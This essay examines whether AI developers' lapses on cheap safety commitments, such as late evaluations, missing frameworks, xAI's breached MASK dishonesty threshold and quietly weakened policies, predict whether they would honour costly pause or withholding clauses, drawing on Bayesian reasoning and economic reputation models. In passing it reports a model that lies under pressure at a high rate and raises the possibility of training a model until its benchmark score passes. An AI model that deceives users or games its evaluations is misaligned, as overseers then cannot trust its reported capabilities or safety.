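# Whether low-stakes lapses predict AI developers' conduct at costly safety thresholds

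## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023 they have published promises about how they will handle severe risks from their models, including help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Some of these promises cost little to keep, such as promises to run certain tests every few months or publish a safety report when a model comes out. Others could cost a great deal, because they would oblige a company to keep a finished model off the market or to stop training the next one while its rivals carry on.

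Developers have broken a fair number of the promises that were easy to keep. Observers disagree about what, if anything, that record implies about the hard ones. The disagreement matters because outsiders have little other evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with over 100 expert contributors, notes that external assessments of whether developers comply with their own policies remain scarce. It also cites a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments. Until 2025 almost no developer had reached a point where keeping its word would require a sacrifice. In 2026 several did, and some of them delayed, withheld or paused.

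### What the developers promise

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will judge and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous AI systems.

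The core of a framework is its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", for each of three kinds of ability. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

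An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated threshold, stated protections will be in place before work continues. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, gives an example. Suppose a model could coach a malicious amateur, someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months but no relevant expertise, to a better than 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer promises to offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract that coaching, and to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot yet do both should neither release nor keep the model. Since tests are imprecise, the developer can act when results suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it.

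Developers often bundle the protections into a safeguard tier, a set they switch on together. Anthropic called its tiers AI Safety Levels and activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025.

The provisions that matter most here are withholding clauses and pause clauses. A withholding clause is a promise not to release a model until the required protections exist. OpenAI has one at its High level, where it may keep developing a model under suitable security but will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A pause clause goes further and stops training or development. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Meta's framework had both clauses, "do not release" at one level and "stop development" at the next. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that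 Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote that commitment in February 2026. NVIDIA's framework does not go as far. At its highest score, the company must produce a detailed risk assessment and get an independent committee's approval, which is much easier than halting development.

A lapse is a failure, intentional or not, to do what a published commitment says. The definition does not cover a company changing a commitment before it comes due, although this may leave the public no better protected than a lapse would.

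### What it costs to keep them

A low-stakes commitment is one that a developer can keep while giving up little revenue, computing power or time. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in its log of policy changes. In October 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Meeting the deadline would have required almost no sacrifice, though by the company's account the extra days improved the tests. A costly threshold is a point at which keeping a commitment means giving up major revenue or a lead over rivals.

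Many cases fall between the two, and some are more demanding than others. In the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had managed the ASL-3 protections alone and "at reasonable costs". Measures that continuously use computing power are more demanding. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring of its models takes roughly 20% of the computing power spent on the monitored activity. Delays are more demanding still. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and Anthropic put off the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling such a delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies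 are rarely more than a few months apart. A single company may be unable to supply the most demanding protections at any price. Anthropic's example is security good enough to stop the most capable intelligence services.

"Cheap" and "costly" are two ends of a scale, and where a promise falls on it depends on the company's circumstances. Publishing a safety report on the day of release takes a few days of writing if the tests are complete. If they are not, keeping the promise means delaying the launch. An ASL-3 requirement is minor for a company that has already built the filters, but close to a ban on sales for one that has not. To learn from a lapse, an observer therefore needs to know what compliance would have cost that company that week, which outsiders seldom know.

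### Four ways a small lapse might bear on a large one

The simplest connection is a shared motive. A company that cares little about safety would miss its reporting deadlines and, for the same reason, refuse to give up a launch. Many people reason this way. After Anthropic rewrote its policy, the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders had come to regard all the laboratories' safety commitments as worthless, and that many now expected Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. However, indifference to safety predicts small lapses only where a company also cares little about its reputation. A company that cares only about its reputation has every reason to keep the promises that are easy to keep, since doing so protects that reputation.

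With a shared weakness, by contrast, the company means what it says but is badly organised. Perhaps nobody is responsible for the deadline, or nobody keeps a list of what the framework requires. Anthropic drew roughly this lesson from its 2024 review, concluding that it had to improve how it tracked compliance. Disorganisation may do more damage at high stakes than it first appears, because developers rely on routine work to tell whether the "if" half of an if-then commitment has been met. In the same review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. But if a test understates a model's ability enough to place it wrongly below the threshold, no executive faces the decision to pause, and the company could break its most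 expensive promise without noticing.

A small breach may also make a large one easier. Staff learn that nothing happens, managers learn that the press moves on, and the next exception is easier to justify. In that case, the lapse changes the company's character as well as reflecting it. One detail of the 2024 review fits this pattern, though it proves little. After the late evaluations, Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six. Its stated reason, that rushed tests are poor tests, is sensible, and changing a rule once to fit practice is not yet a slide. A series of such changes, each larger than the last, would be.

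Finally, small lapses may not predict conduct at costly thresholds at all, because different people make the two kinds of decision under different incentives. An overworked team may let a report slip without anyone senior hearing of it, but senior people decide whether to withhold a model. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Staff, journalists and regulators are also more likely to be watching a decision like this. If small lapses aren't predictive, a record of keeping small promises isn't either, so a company that has always published on time might still give way if enough money is at stake.

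These possibilities do not exclude one another, and the same company may show different ones in different years.

### How far one lapse should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement precise. Call a developer reliable (R) if it would honour a pause or withholding clause when that is expensive, and unreliable (U) if it would not. Let L stand for a lapse on a cheap commitment. In its odds form the rule is:

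P(R | L) / P(U | L) = [P(R) / P(U)] × [P(L | R) / P(L | U)]

The left side is the odds that the developer is reliable, given that it has lapsed. The first bracket is the odds before the lapse. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a reliable developer lapses divided by the probability that an unreliable one does.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a developer is reliable, and thinks that an unreliable developer lapses 80% of the time and a reliable one 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625, so a lapse lowers the odds to 0.625 to 1. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, 0.625 / 1.625, or about 38%. If the observer instead thinks that a reliable developer lapses only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625 and the probability falls to 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 6%, so the same lapse is much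 stronger evidence that the developer is unreliable.

| How often a reliable developer lapses | Likelihood ratio of a lapse | Probability of reliability after a lapse | Probability of reliability after a kept promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.625 | 38% | 71% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
| 5% | 0.0625 | 6% | 83% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates for AI developers, but they show where people disagree. Someone who treats a late safety report as proof of bad faith and someone who dismisses it may agree about how unreliable companies behave but disagree about how often a reliable company would make the same lapse. A low rate seems right if the promise was simple and the company had only to post a finished document. The rate must be higher for vague or numerous duties, since any organisation with enough written obligations will miss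 some. Anthropic's review found four shortfalls in one year, two of them partly because of ambiguous wording.

The top row of the table shows the case of no link, where both kinds of developer lapse equally often and a lapse doesn't help tell them apart. If a shared motive or weakness makes the rates differ, a lapse becomes informative. The formula fits the causal path less well, because Bayes' rule treats a lapse only as evidence of what the company was already like. A breach might itself make the company less reliable, even where the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

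Three cautions apply to using the rule in practice. First, the result depends on the starting estimate. The Carnegie primer warns against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and a reader who accepts this might start at 20% instead of 50%. With rates of 80% and 50%, a lapse then lowers the estimate only to about 14%, so most of the pessimism comes from the starting estimate. Second, repeated lapses compound only if they are independent. Three independent lapses at those rates would lower a starting estimate of 50% to about 20%, but three late reports from one understaffed team are closer to a single piece of evidence. Third, outsiders see only the lapses that come to light. Anthropic published its own three-day delay, but a company that never audits itself would have had nothing to publish, so a count of known lapses may partly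 measure candour.

### Where evidence on each link can come from

Evidence on the shared motive comes from economic models and experiments. The models show when a firm that seeks only profit would keep small promises and break large ones, and the experiments expose the same people to both small and large temptations. Experiments can also test the causal path if they follow people over time to see whether a first small dishonesty makes the next one larger.

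Histories of industrial disasters are the natural evidence on shared weakness, because investigators have reconstructed in detail which routine checks failed beforehand. But they leave out the many firms that had similar lapses and no disaster. Statistical studies of companies avoid this problem by counting minor and serious violations across whole industries. They can show whether the two are linked, but a correlation alone rarely distinguishes bad motives from bad organisation. Arms control offers cases where states committed minor treaty violations, only some of which preceded a major one. These cases are mainly evidence about motive and the causal path.

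The most direct test of the claim that there is no link between low-stakes lapses and conduct at costly thresholds is what developers did in 2026 when restraint was expensive, and whether pressure from staff and outside scrutiny increased as the stakes rose. A company may pause for reasons of its own, so its restraint shows that it kept a costly promise only if a written commitment caused that restraint.

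## Cheap commitments that were broken, and whether inattention explains them

Nobody has measured how often a reliable developer lapses, but researchers have measured something similar, how often companies can show that they kept their public promises. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

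The commitments include attacking a model before release to find its faults, protecting its weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and reporting publicly on its abilities and risks. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 indicators based on the wording of the White House text and gave each company one point or zero on each. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

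The average company earned 53.3% of the points, and scores ran from 13.3% to 83.3%. On weight security the average was 17%, and eleven companies got nothing. (The results section of the paper prints 22.9% for this commitment, but only the 17% in the abstract fits the company scores that the paper reports.)

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. For the other seven, a zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show compliance, so a company with excellent security and a policy of not discussing it would score zero on security. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. The scores can also overstate compliance. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images,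 many of them because they make no models that produce either.

The public reporting commitment is the clearest test, because a company breaks it by not publishing the required information. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps sell them. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, missed the indicators for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, though a few paragraphs might have been enough to meet both.

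Some commitments are worded so vaguely that it is hard to tell whether a company broke them. Google, Microsoft and Meta promised the White House that they would reward outsiders who report problems. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024), the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman points out that their schemes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, but he concedes that such a scheme arguably complies.

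None of the sixteen companies satisfied every indicator. Even if only some of the gaps are real lapses, knowing that a company missed something barely helps distinguish good companies from bad ones, so the likelihood ratio must be close to 1. Any useful evidence has to come from which promises a company missed, when it missed them, and what it did next.

### Late reports, missing frameworks and a broken threshold

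Anthropic's 2024 shortfalls are the mildest. Besides the three-day overrun and the tests that may have understated a model's ability, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) mentions confusion over how to record changes to "placeholder" evaluations, the provisional tests named in the policy. Anthropic had replaced some of them without amending the policy. According to Anthropic, as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* on the forum LessWrong, the old text was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment, and the new tests were better.

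xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed a deadline by much more. In its draft framework of 20 February 2025, xAI (2025) left most of its thresholds as "X%" with an example beside them, and promised an updated version within three months. The next version carries the date 20 August. In the meantime the company released Grok 4. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that xAI had disclosed no safety testing for the model, although at Seoul it had promised openness about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is also dated 20 August, at least a month after the launch. Fortune added that other leading laboratories had drawn criticism over delays.

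Some companies that signed at Seoul seem to have published no framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published a standing policy on catastrophic risk after the summit. Six of the sixteen signatories are not among them: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some of the six may have issued documents that did not meet Zhu's definition, and some may build nothing near the frontier. Even so, a basic framework takes little effort to write.

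Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks companies' safety policies. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run more. A week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that users had already been using an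 unannounced model for seven days. If Google did run the extra tests, it kept its promise to evaluate but did not publish the results.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same month, its first model at the High level for cyberattack ability. Gallagher reads the company's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Such safeguards take more work than publishing a report on time, so this promise is closer to the demanding end of the scale.

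The clearest case is again at xAI, because the company had committed to a number. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) required a model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark to be below 50% for deployment. MASK compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Six days after the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% for a coding model that customers could already use.

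xAI offered reasons for not worrying. Its safety training, which teaches the model to answer anything short of a clearly prohibited request, might partly explain the score. The model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's, and the company did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. But the deployment condition made no exception for coding models, and xAI did not mention the condition in the card. Its February draft had allowed that a release might bring benefits that outweigh a bad score on one benchmark, yet the company claimed no such exception here. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater in a model that acts through tools.

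xAI breached this condition of release within a week of publishing it. Of these lapses, this breach most resembles the decisions a developer would face at a costly threshold, because a condition of release is a small-scale commitment to withhold a model.

### What inattention and bad faith predict

An inattentive company loses track of a promise it means to keep, while a company in bad faith knowingly breaks a promise because keeping it is inconvenient. The two should leave different evidence, although each kind of evidence has another possible explanation.

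| Test | Inattention predicts | Bad faith predicts | Why the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Errors fall without regard to the company's interest | Errors save the company time or money | Forgetting a duty nearly always saves effort |
| Timing | Lapses occur throughout the year | Lapses cluster at launches | Staff are busiest, and most duties fall due, at launches |
| Self-disclosure | The company reports a lapse once it notices | The company conceals or disputes it | Outsiders never learn of some lapses |
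| Repair | The company changes its practice | The company changes the rule, or nothing | Some rules deserve changing |
| Repetition | Lapses become rarer after a warning | Lapses continue | One overstretched team can fail repeatedly |

Forgetting a duty never creates extra work, so the fact that a single lapse favored the company is poor evidence against inattention. Favoring the company is better evidence when a commitment is ambiguous and the company must choose how to read it. Google chose a reading under which a large jump in performance required no newly published evaluation, and OpenAI chose one under which a safeguard did not apply. Both readings let a product ship. Anthropic also took the convenient view of its placeholder tests, though it had much less to gain. Outsiders rarely hear about ambiguities that a company resolved against its own interest, so the known cases are a biased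 sample.

Timing supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle much. The Google and OpenAI disputes and both Grok releases involve launches that went ahead while a document or safeguard was missing or in dispute. Transformer gives an older example, citing a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week, and a whistleblower's claim that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. An honest but exhausted team might behave the same way. Lapses with no launch at stake are easier to interpret, and Anthropic's late evaluations seem to be an example.

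The companies differed in how they disclosed their lapses. Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them. OpenAI raised the possible shortfall in its own report. xAI printed the figure that broke its rule, which a company trying to hide the breach would have left out, but *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, another LessWrong post, points out that the company never directly acknowledged the breach. The reasons xAI gave show that someone there had looked at the score and decided that it did not matter, and it's hard to believe that everyone involved had forgotten a threshold published six days earlier. Neither inattention nor deceit explains this case well, and xAI seems instead to have treated its own condition as advice.

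Even Anthropic's response to its lapses has been mixed. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to a process for staff to report possible noncompliance anonymously to the officer in charge. But Anthropic also concluded from its 2024 review that its rules needed more flexibility, such as a longer interval between evaluations.

xAI's next scores fell below the line, but only just. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for a model that Microsoft hosts, lists a dishonesty rate of 0.47, and Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. That may be real improvement, or it may be training until the score passes. With its reasoning switched off, Grok 4 Fast scored 0.63. In June 2026, according to Zhu, xAI replaced the numerical condition with a general statement about acceptable risk and published no account of the change. The threshold had lasted ten months.

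xAI is also the only company here with a run of lapses: a late framework, a late model card and a breached condition, all within about seven months. These may not be independent, since one small team could have been behind all of them. After August 2025, however, xAI could no longer plead that it had no finished framework to follow.

People can also persuade themselves that a promise does not apply, which falls between forgetting it and deliberately breaking it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. The Google and OpenAI disputes look more like self-persuasion than like either column of the table. This pattern is worrying for costly thresholds because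 an interpretation that allows a launch becomes more tempting as the launch becomes more valuable.

### Which changes companies leave unannounced

The cases above are few, and critics picked most of them because they looked bad. Revisions of safety frameworks are a larger and less selective sample. They also solve the problem with the direction test, since a company can revise a promise to be either stronger or weaker. A revision is not in itself a lapse, but if a company carelessly leaves changes out of its own account of them, it should omit the ones that strengthen promises about as often as the ones that weaken them.

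In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues warned that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a log of changes. Zhu later measured how well companies disclosed such changes, tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding the text is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

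Some changes are only partly announced. Microsoft, for example, lengthened the interval between its framework reviews from six months to twelve and described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence". A reader learns that the schedule changed but not whether reviews became more or less frequent. Only the strict standard treats such partial announcements as silent.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the changes. The four that didn't were all xAI's. Of the 392 material changes in those eight pairs, 64% were silent on the strict standard and 30% on the lenient one. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That share excludes 173 newly added commitments. If additions count as strengthening, weakenings make up a little under half of all changes.

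On the strict standard, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Google DeepMind's framework had defined one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, in terms of progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version refers only to "historical rates", and the announcement described the definitions as sharpened.

Inattention alone cannot easily explain this gap. A writer who overlooks changes because there are too many of them, or because another team made them, has no reason to overlook weakenings more often than strengthenings. Overall, 66% of the changes were silent. At that rate, about 123 weakenings and 35 strengthenings would have been silent. The actual numbers were 130 and 28, a difference of only about seven changes on each side. Still, weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs, though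 several pairs contain only two to four strengthenings.

Zhu compares this pattern with two theories of organisations. The first, from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, is that specialisation stops anyone from seeing all of an organisation's deviations at once. This explains why so much goes unreported, but not why weakenings go unreported more often than other changes. The second, which fits better, is that organisations separate the structure they show outsiders from what they do. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new measures and keen to describe them.

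It is unclear how much the gap shows, because it depends on the strict standard. On the lenient standard it almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings unmentioned. Companies therefore mention both kinds of change about equally often, but they are less likely to make the direction clear when they weaken a commitment.

The coding is also least reliable in separating full from partial announcements. Claude, Anthropic's language model, first coded all 710 commitments, including those in Anthropic's own policy. Zhu, who designed the coding rules and holds the hypothesis, reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Later re-runs led to further corrections, but no second human coded any commitments. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty, their agreement with Zhu on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1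 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial. The corrections reduced the gap from 25 percentage points to 18 but never reversed it.

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether companies in other industries describe their revisions any better. It gives every commitment the same weight, so a changed review schedule counts as much as a changed condition for release.

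The second limitation matters for costly thresholds, since companies announced some of their largest retreats openly. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a High-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its pause clause in 2026. On the strict standard, 53% of changes to what a test result obliges a company to do were silent, compared with 78% of changes to internal governance, although Zhu does not test differences between categories. An important exception to this openness came in 2024, when Anthropic dropped a broad commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. It promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's account of the revision.

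## Economic models of firms that keep small promises and break large ones

The record of lapses leaves the developers' motives uncertain. Economists avoid this difficulty by assuming that a firm cares only about money and working out which promises it would keep. If such a firm would keep every promise that costs little, then a company's clean record on those promises cannot show that it cares about anything besides money.

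### The price of breaking a promise

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, model sellers whose promises no court will enforce and whose managers place no value on honesty. Buyers cannot judge quality before paying, but if a seller cheats, they tell one another at once and never trust it again. The seller weighs the one-time gain from cheating against the profits it would lose from returning customers. If its price only just covers its costs, it has no such profits to lose, so it always cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality. Honest trade is possible only at a higher price, which includes a premium the seller would lose by cheating.

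Suppose a firm earns a premium of $100 million a year because customers trust it, and the interest rate is 5%. Its goodwill is worth $100 million / 0.05 = $2 billion today. If everybody would notice a breach, the firm keeps any promise that costs less than that.

In practice people miss some breaches. Let C be the cost of keeping a promise, p the chance that outsiders notice a breach, and L the loss that follows if they do. Breaking the promise saves C and costs p × L on average, so a self-interested firm keeps the promise when

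C ≤ p × L

A firm with $2 billion of goodwill keeps a promise that costs $1 million even if outsiders notice only one breach in ten, because the expected loss from breaking it is 0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million. The same firm breaks a promise that costs $5 billion even if everyone notices, because it has only $2 billion of goodwill to lose. Observers could not have predicted this from watching it keep a hundred cheap promises.

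The result depends on the loss being the same for every breach. Klein and Leffler's buyers abandon a cheating seller completely, however little it cheated. Real customers may forgive a late document and leave over a dangerous product, and customers are not the only people who can make a breach expensive. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) note that a firm that breaks its promises may leave employees aggrieved and damage morale. If the loss grows with the stakes, the answer can reverse:

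| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Chance of notice | Loss from a noticed breach | Expected loss | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, fixed loss | $1 million | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | Keep |
| Costly, fixed loss | $5 billion | 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | Break |
| Cheap, growing loss | $1 million | 10% | $1.2 million | $120,000 | Break |
| Costly, growing loss | $5 billion | 100% | $6 billion | $6 billion | Keep |

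In the lower two rows the loss is 1.2 times the cost that the firm avoids, so the cost cancels out of the rule. The firm keeps a promise whenever the chance that a breach is noticed is above 1 / 1.2, or about 83%. It therefore misses deadlines that nobody checks but honours the pause that its whole industry is watching.

A mixture of the two cases is more plausible than either alone. If a public breach costs the firm $2 billion plus 80 cents for every dollar it saves, the firm keeps public promises that cost up to $10 billion, where the loss from a breach ($2 billion + $8 billion) equals the saving. Whether a self-interested developer would honour a pause clause therefore depends heavily on how steeply its losses rise with the size of the breach, which cannot be inferred from its record on cheap promises.

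### Promises that give way when the temptation peaks

What a firm gives up by keeping a promise also changes over time. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, analyzed this for firms that keep prices high by tacit agreement, without a contract. Any of these firms could take the whole market by cutting its price slightly, but each refrains for fear that the others would respond with a price war.

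Suppose N firms agree to keep prices high and each earns a profit of Π. A firm that cheats earns about N × Π for one period, so it gains about (N − 1) × Π. It cheats if this gain exceeds K, the future profits it would lose in the price war that follows. A boom raises Π but not K, because K depends on the average demand firms expect in later periods. If four firms earn $1 billion each and K is $5 billion, a firm would gain $3 billion by cheating, so the agreement holds. If a boom doubles profits, the gain rises to $6 billion and the agreement collapses.

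In the model, the firms anticipate the temptation to cheat and lower their price until no firm would gain by cheating, so the agreement survives. In this example, each firm then earns a profit of about $1.67 billion, a third of $5 billion. No firm ever cheats, but the agreement becomes less demanding just when keeping its original terms would have cost the most.

For AI developers, this suggests that a company would rewrite a pause clause before reaching the threshold, so an observer who counted only breaches would find none. Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" fits this pattern, but that alone does not show that rising commercial stakes caused the change. The analogy is also incomplete because cartel members punish one another, while a developer makes its promise to the public.

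Rotemberg and Saloner found evidence for their model in the behavior of cartels. Price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s came in periods of high demand, and cement prices tended to fall when the economy was growing. These findings contradicted economists' common belief that price wars happen in recessions.

### Imitating a company that means it

The rule treats goodwill as something a firm already has. It leaves open why people would infer anything about a firm's future conduct from its past conduct, which economists found surprisingly hard to explain. Reinhard Selten posed the problem with a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. In each town the store can start a costly price war or share the market. It might fight early to deter later competitors. But in the last town there is nobody left to deter, so it shares. The last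 competitor can work this out, so fighting in the second-to-last town deters nobody either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the store never fights.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoided this conclusion by assuming that competitors think there is a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. A "weak" store prefers sharing but can imitate a strong one.

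In their example a competitor gains 0.5 by entering if the store shares, loses 0.5 if it fights, and gets nothing by staying out, so it enters only if it thinks the store is at least as likely to share as to fight. Fighting costs a weak store 1, sharing gives it 0, and an absent competitor is worth more than 1. Competitors start with a 10% belief that the store is strong. The game then goes as follows:

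- With five or more towns left, a weak store would certainly fight, so nobody enters. 
- With four left, a weak store might give way if someone challenged it, but the risk is still too great and the competitor stays out.
- With three left, the competitor enters. A weak store fights with probability one third, so the overall chance of a fight is 10% + (90% × 1/3) = 40%. If the store does fight, the chance that it is strong rises to 10% / 40% = 25%. If it shares, everyone knows that it is weak, and every later competitor enters.
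- In the last town a weak store always shares.

Even if competitors think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is strong, none of them enters while more than ten towns remain.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result by assuming a different doubt, in which competitors suspect that the established firm may follow a fixed habit, such as always responding aggressively. Without some such doubt, competitors would learn nothing from the firm's past behaviour, because they would already know what it would do. The paper also showed that a reputation is worth more to a firm that can use it more often, and that such a firm will pay more to acquire it.

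These stores want to seem tough, but the same reasoning applies to a company that wants to seem reliable. The strong type here is a developer that would honour an expensive promise for its own reasons. The weak type would not, but it benefits when customers, staff and legislators believe it would, so it keeps its promises as long as doing so preserves that impression.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that a weak store may fight a competitor's entry even when every competitor knows it is weak, as long as they are unsure whether the others know. Similarly, a developer can have reason to keep its small promises after many observers have privately stopped believing its large ones.

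In Kreps and Wilson's game every town is worth the same, so the weak store gives way because time is running out. A developer's promises, however, differ in size. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and whose reliability shows only in their actions. That person can benefit from being accurate and useful for a time and then, in some situations, "cashing in" the resulting trust. By the rule above, a dishonest adviser whose credibility will earn $10 million tells the truth on every matter worth less than that and lies about the first one worth more. Until then, the adviser behaves exactly as an honest one would. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in a study of spies who conceal what they know, write that trust-building usually comes first in such models and that the exploitation that follows destroys the trust.

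### What a kept promise and a broken one reveal

Outsiders cannot see how much a company values its reputation, but they can infer a limit from each promise it keeps or breaks. A self-interested firm keeps a promise when the value it places on its reputation (L) is at least the cost of keeping the promise (C) divided by the chance that outsiders would check (p). If it keeps a promise that costs $1 million to keep and that outsiders would check one time in ten, they can infer only that it values its reputation at $10 million or more. To keep a $5 billion promise in full public view, it would have to value its reputation at 500 times that minimum, or $5 billion.

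If the firm deliberately breaks the $1 million promise, it must value its reputation at less than $10 million, so it would not give up $5 billion to protect that reputation. Deliberately breaking a cheap promise is therefore strong evidence of what a company will do at a costly threshold, while keeping one is only weak evidence.

Kreps and Wilson's game has the same asymmetry. While five or more towns remain, a fight would leave the competitors' estimate of the chance that the store is strong at 10%, because a weak store would have fought too. But a strong store never shares a market, so Kreps and Wilson call a single act of sharing "conclusive proof" that the store is weak.

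Even when a company breaks a small promise deliberately, inferring that it would break a large one relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the company loses as much from a small breach as from a large one. A company that does not fear the reaction to a late report may well fear the reaction to an unsafe launch. The second is that a company would keep a large promise only if it cared about promises as such. Some people care a great deal about preventing a catastrophe and very little about paperwork.

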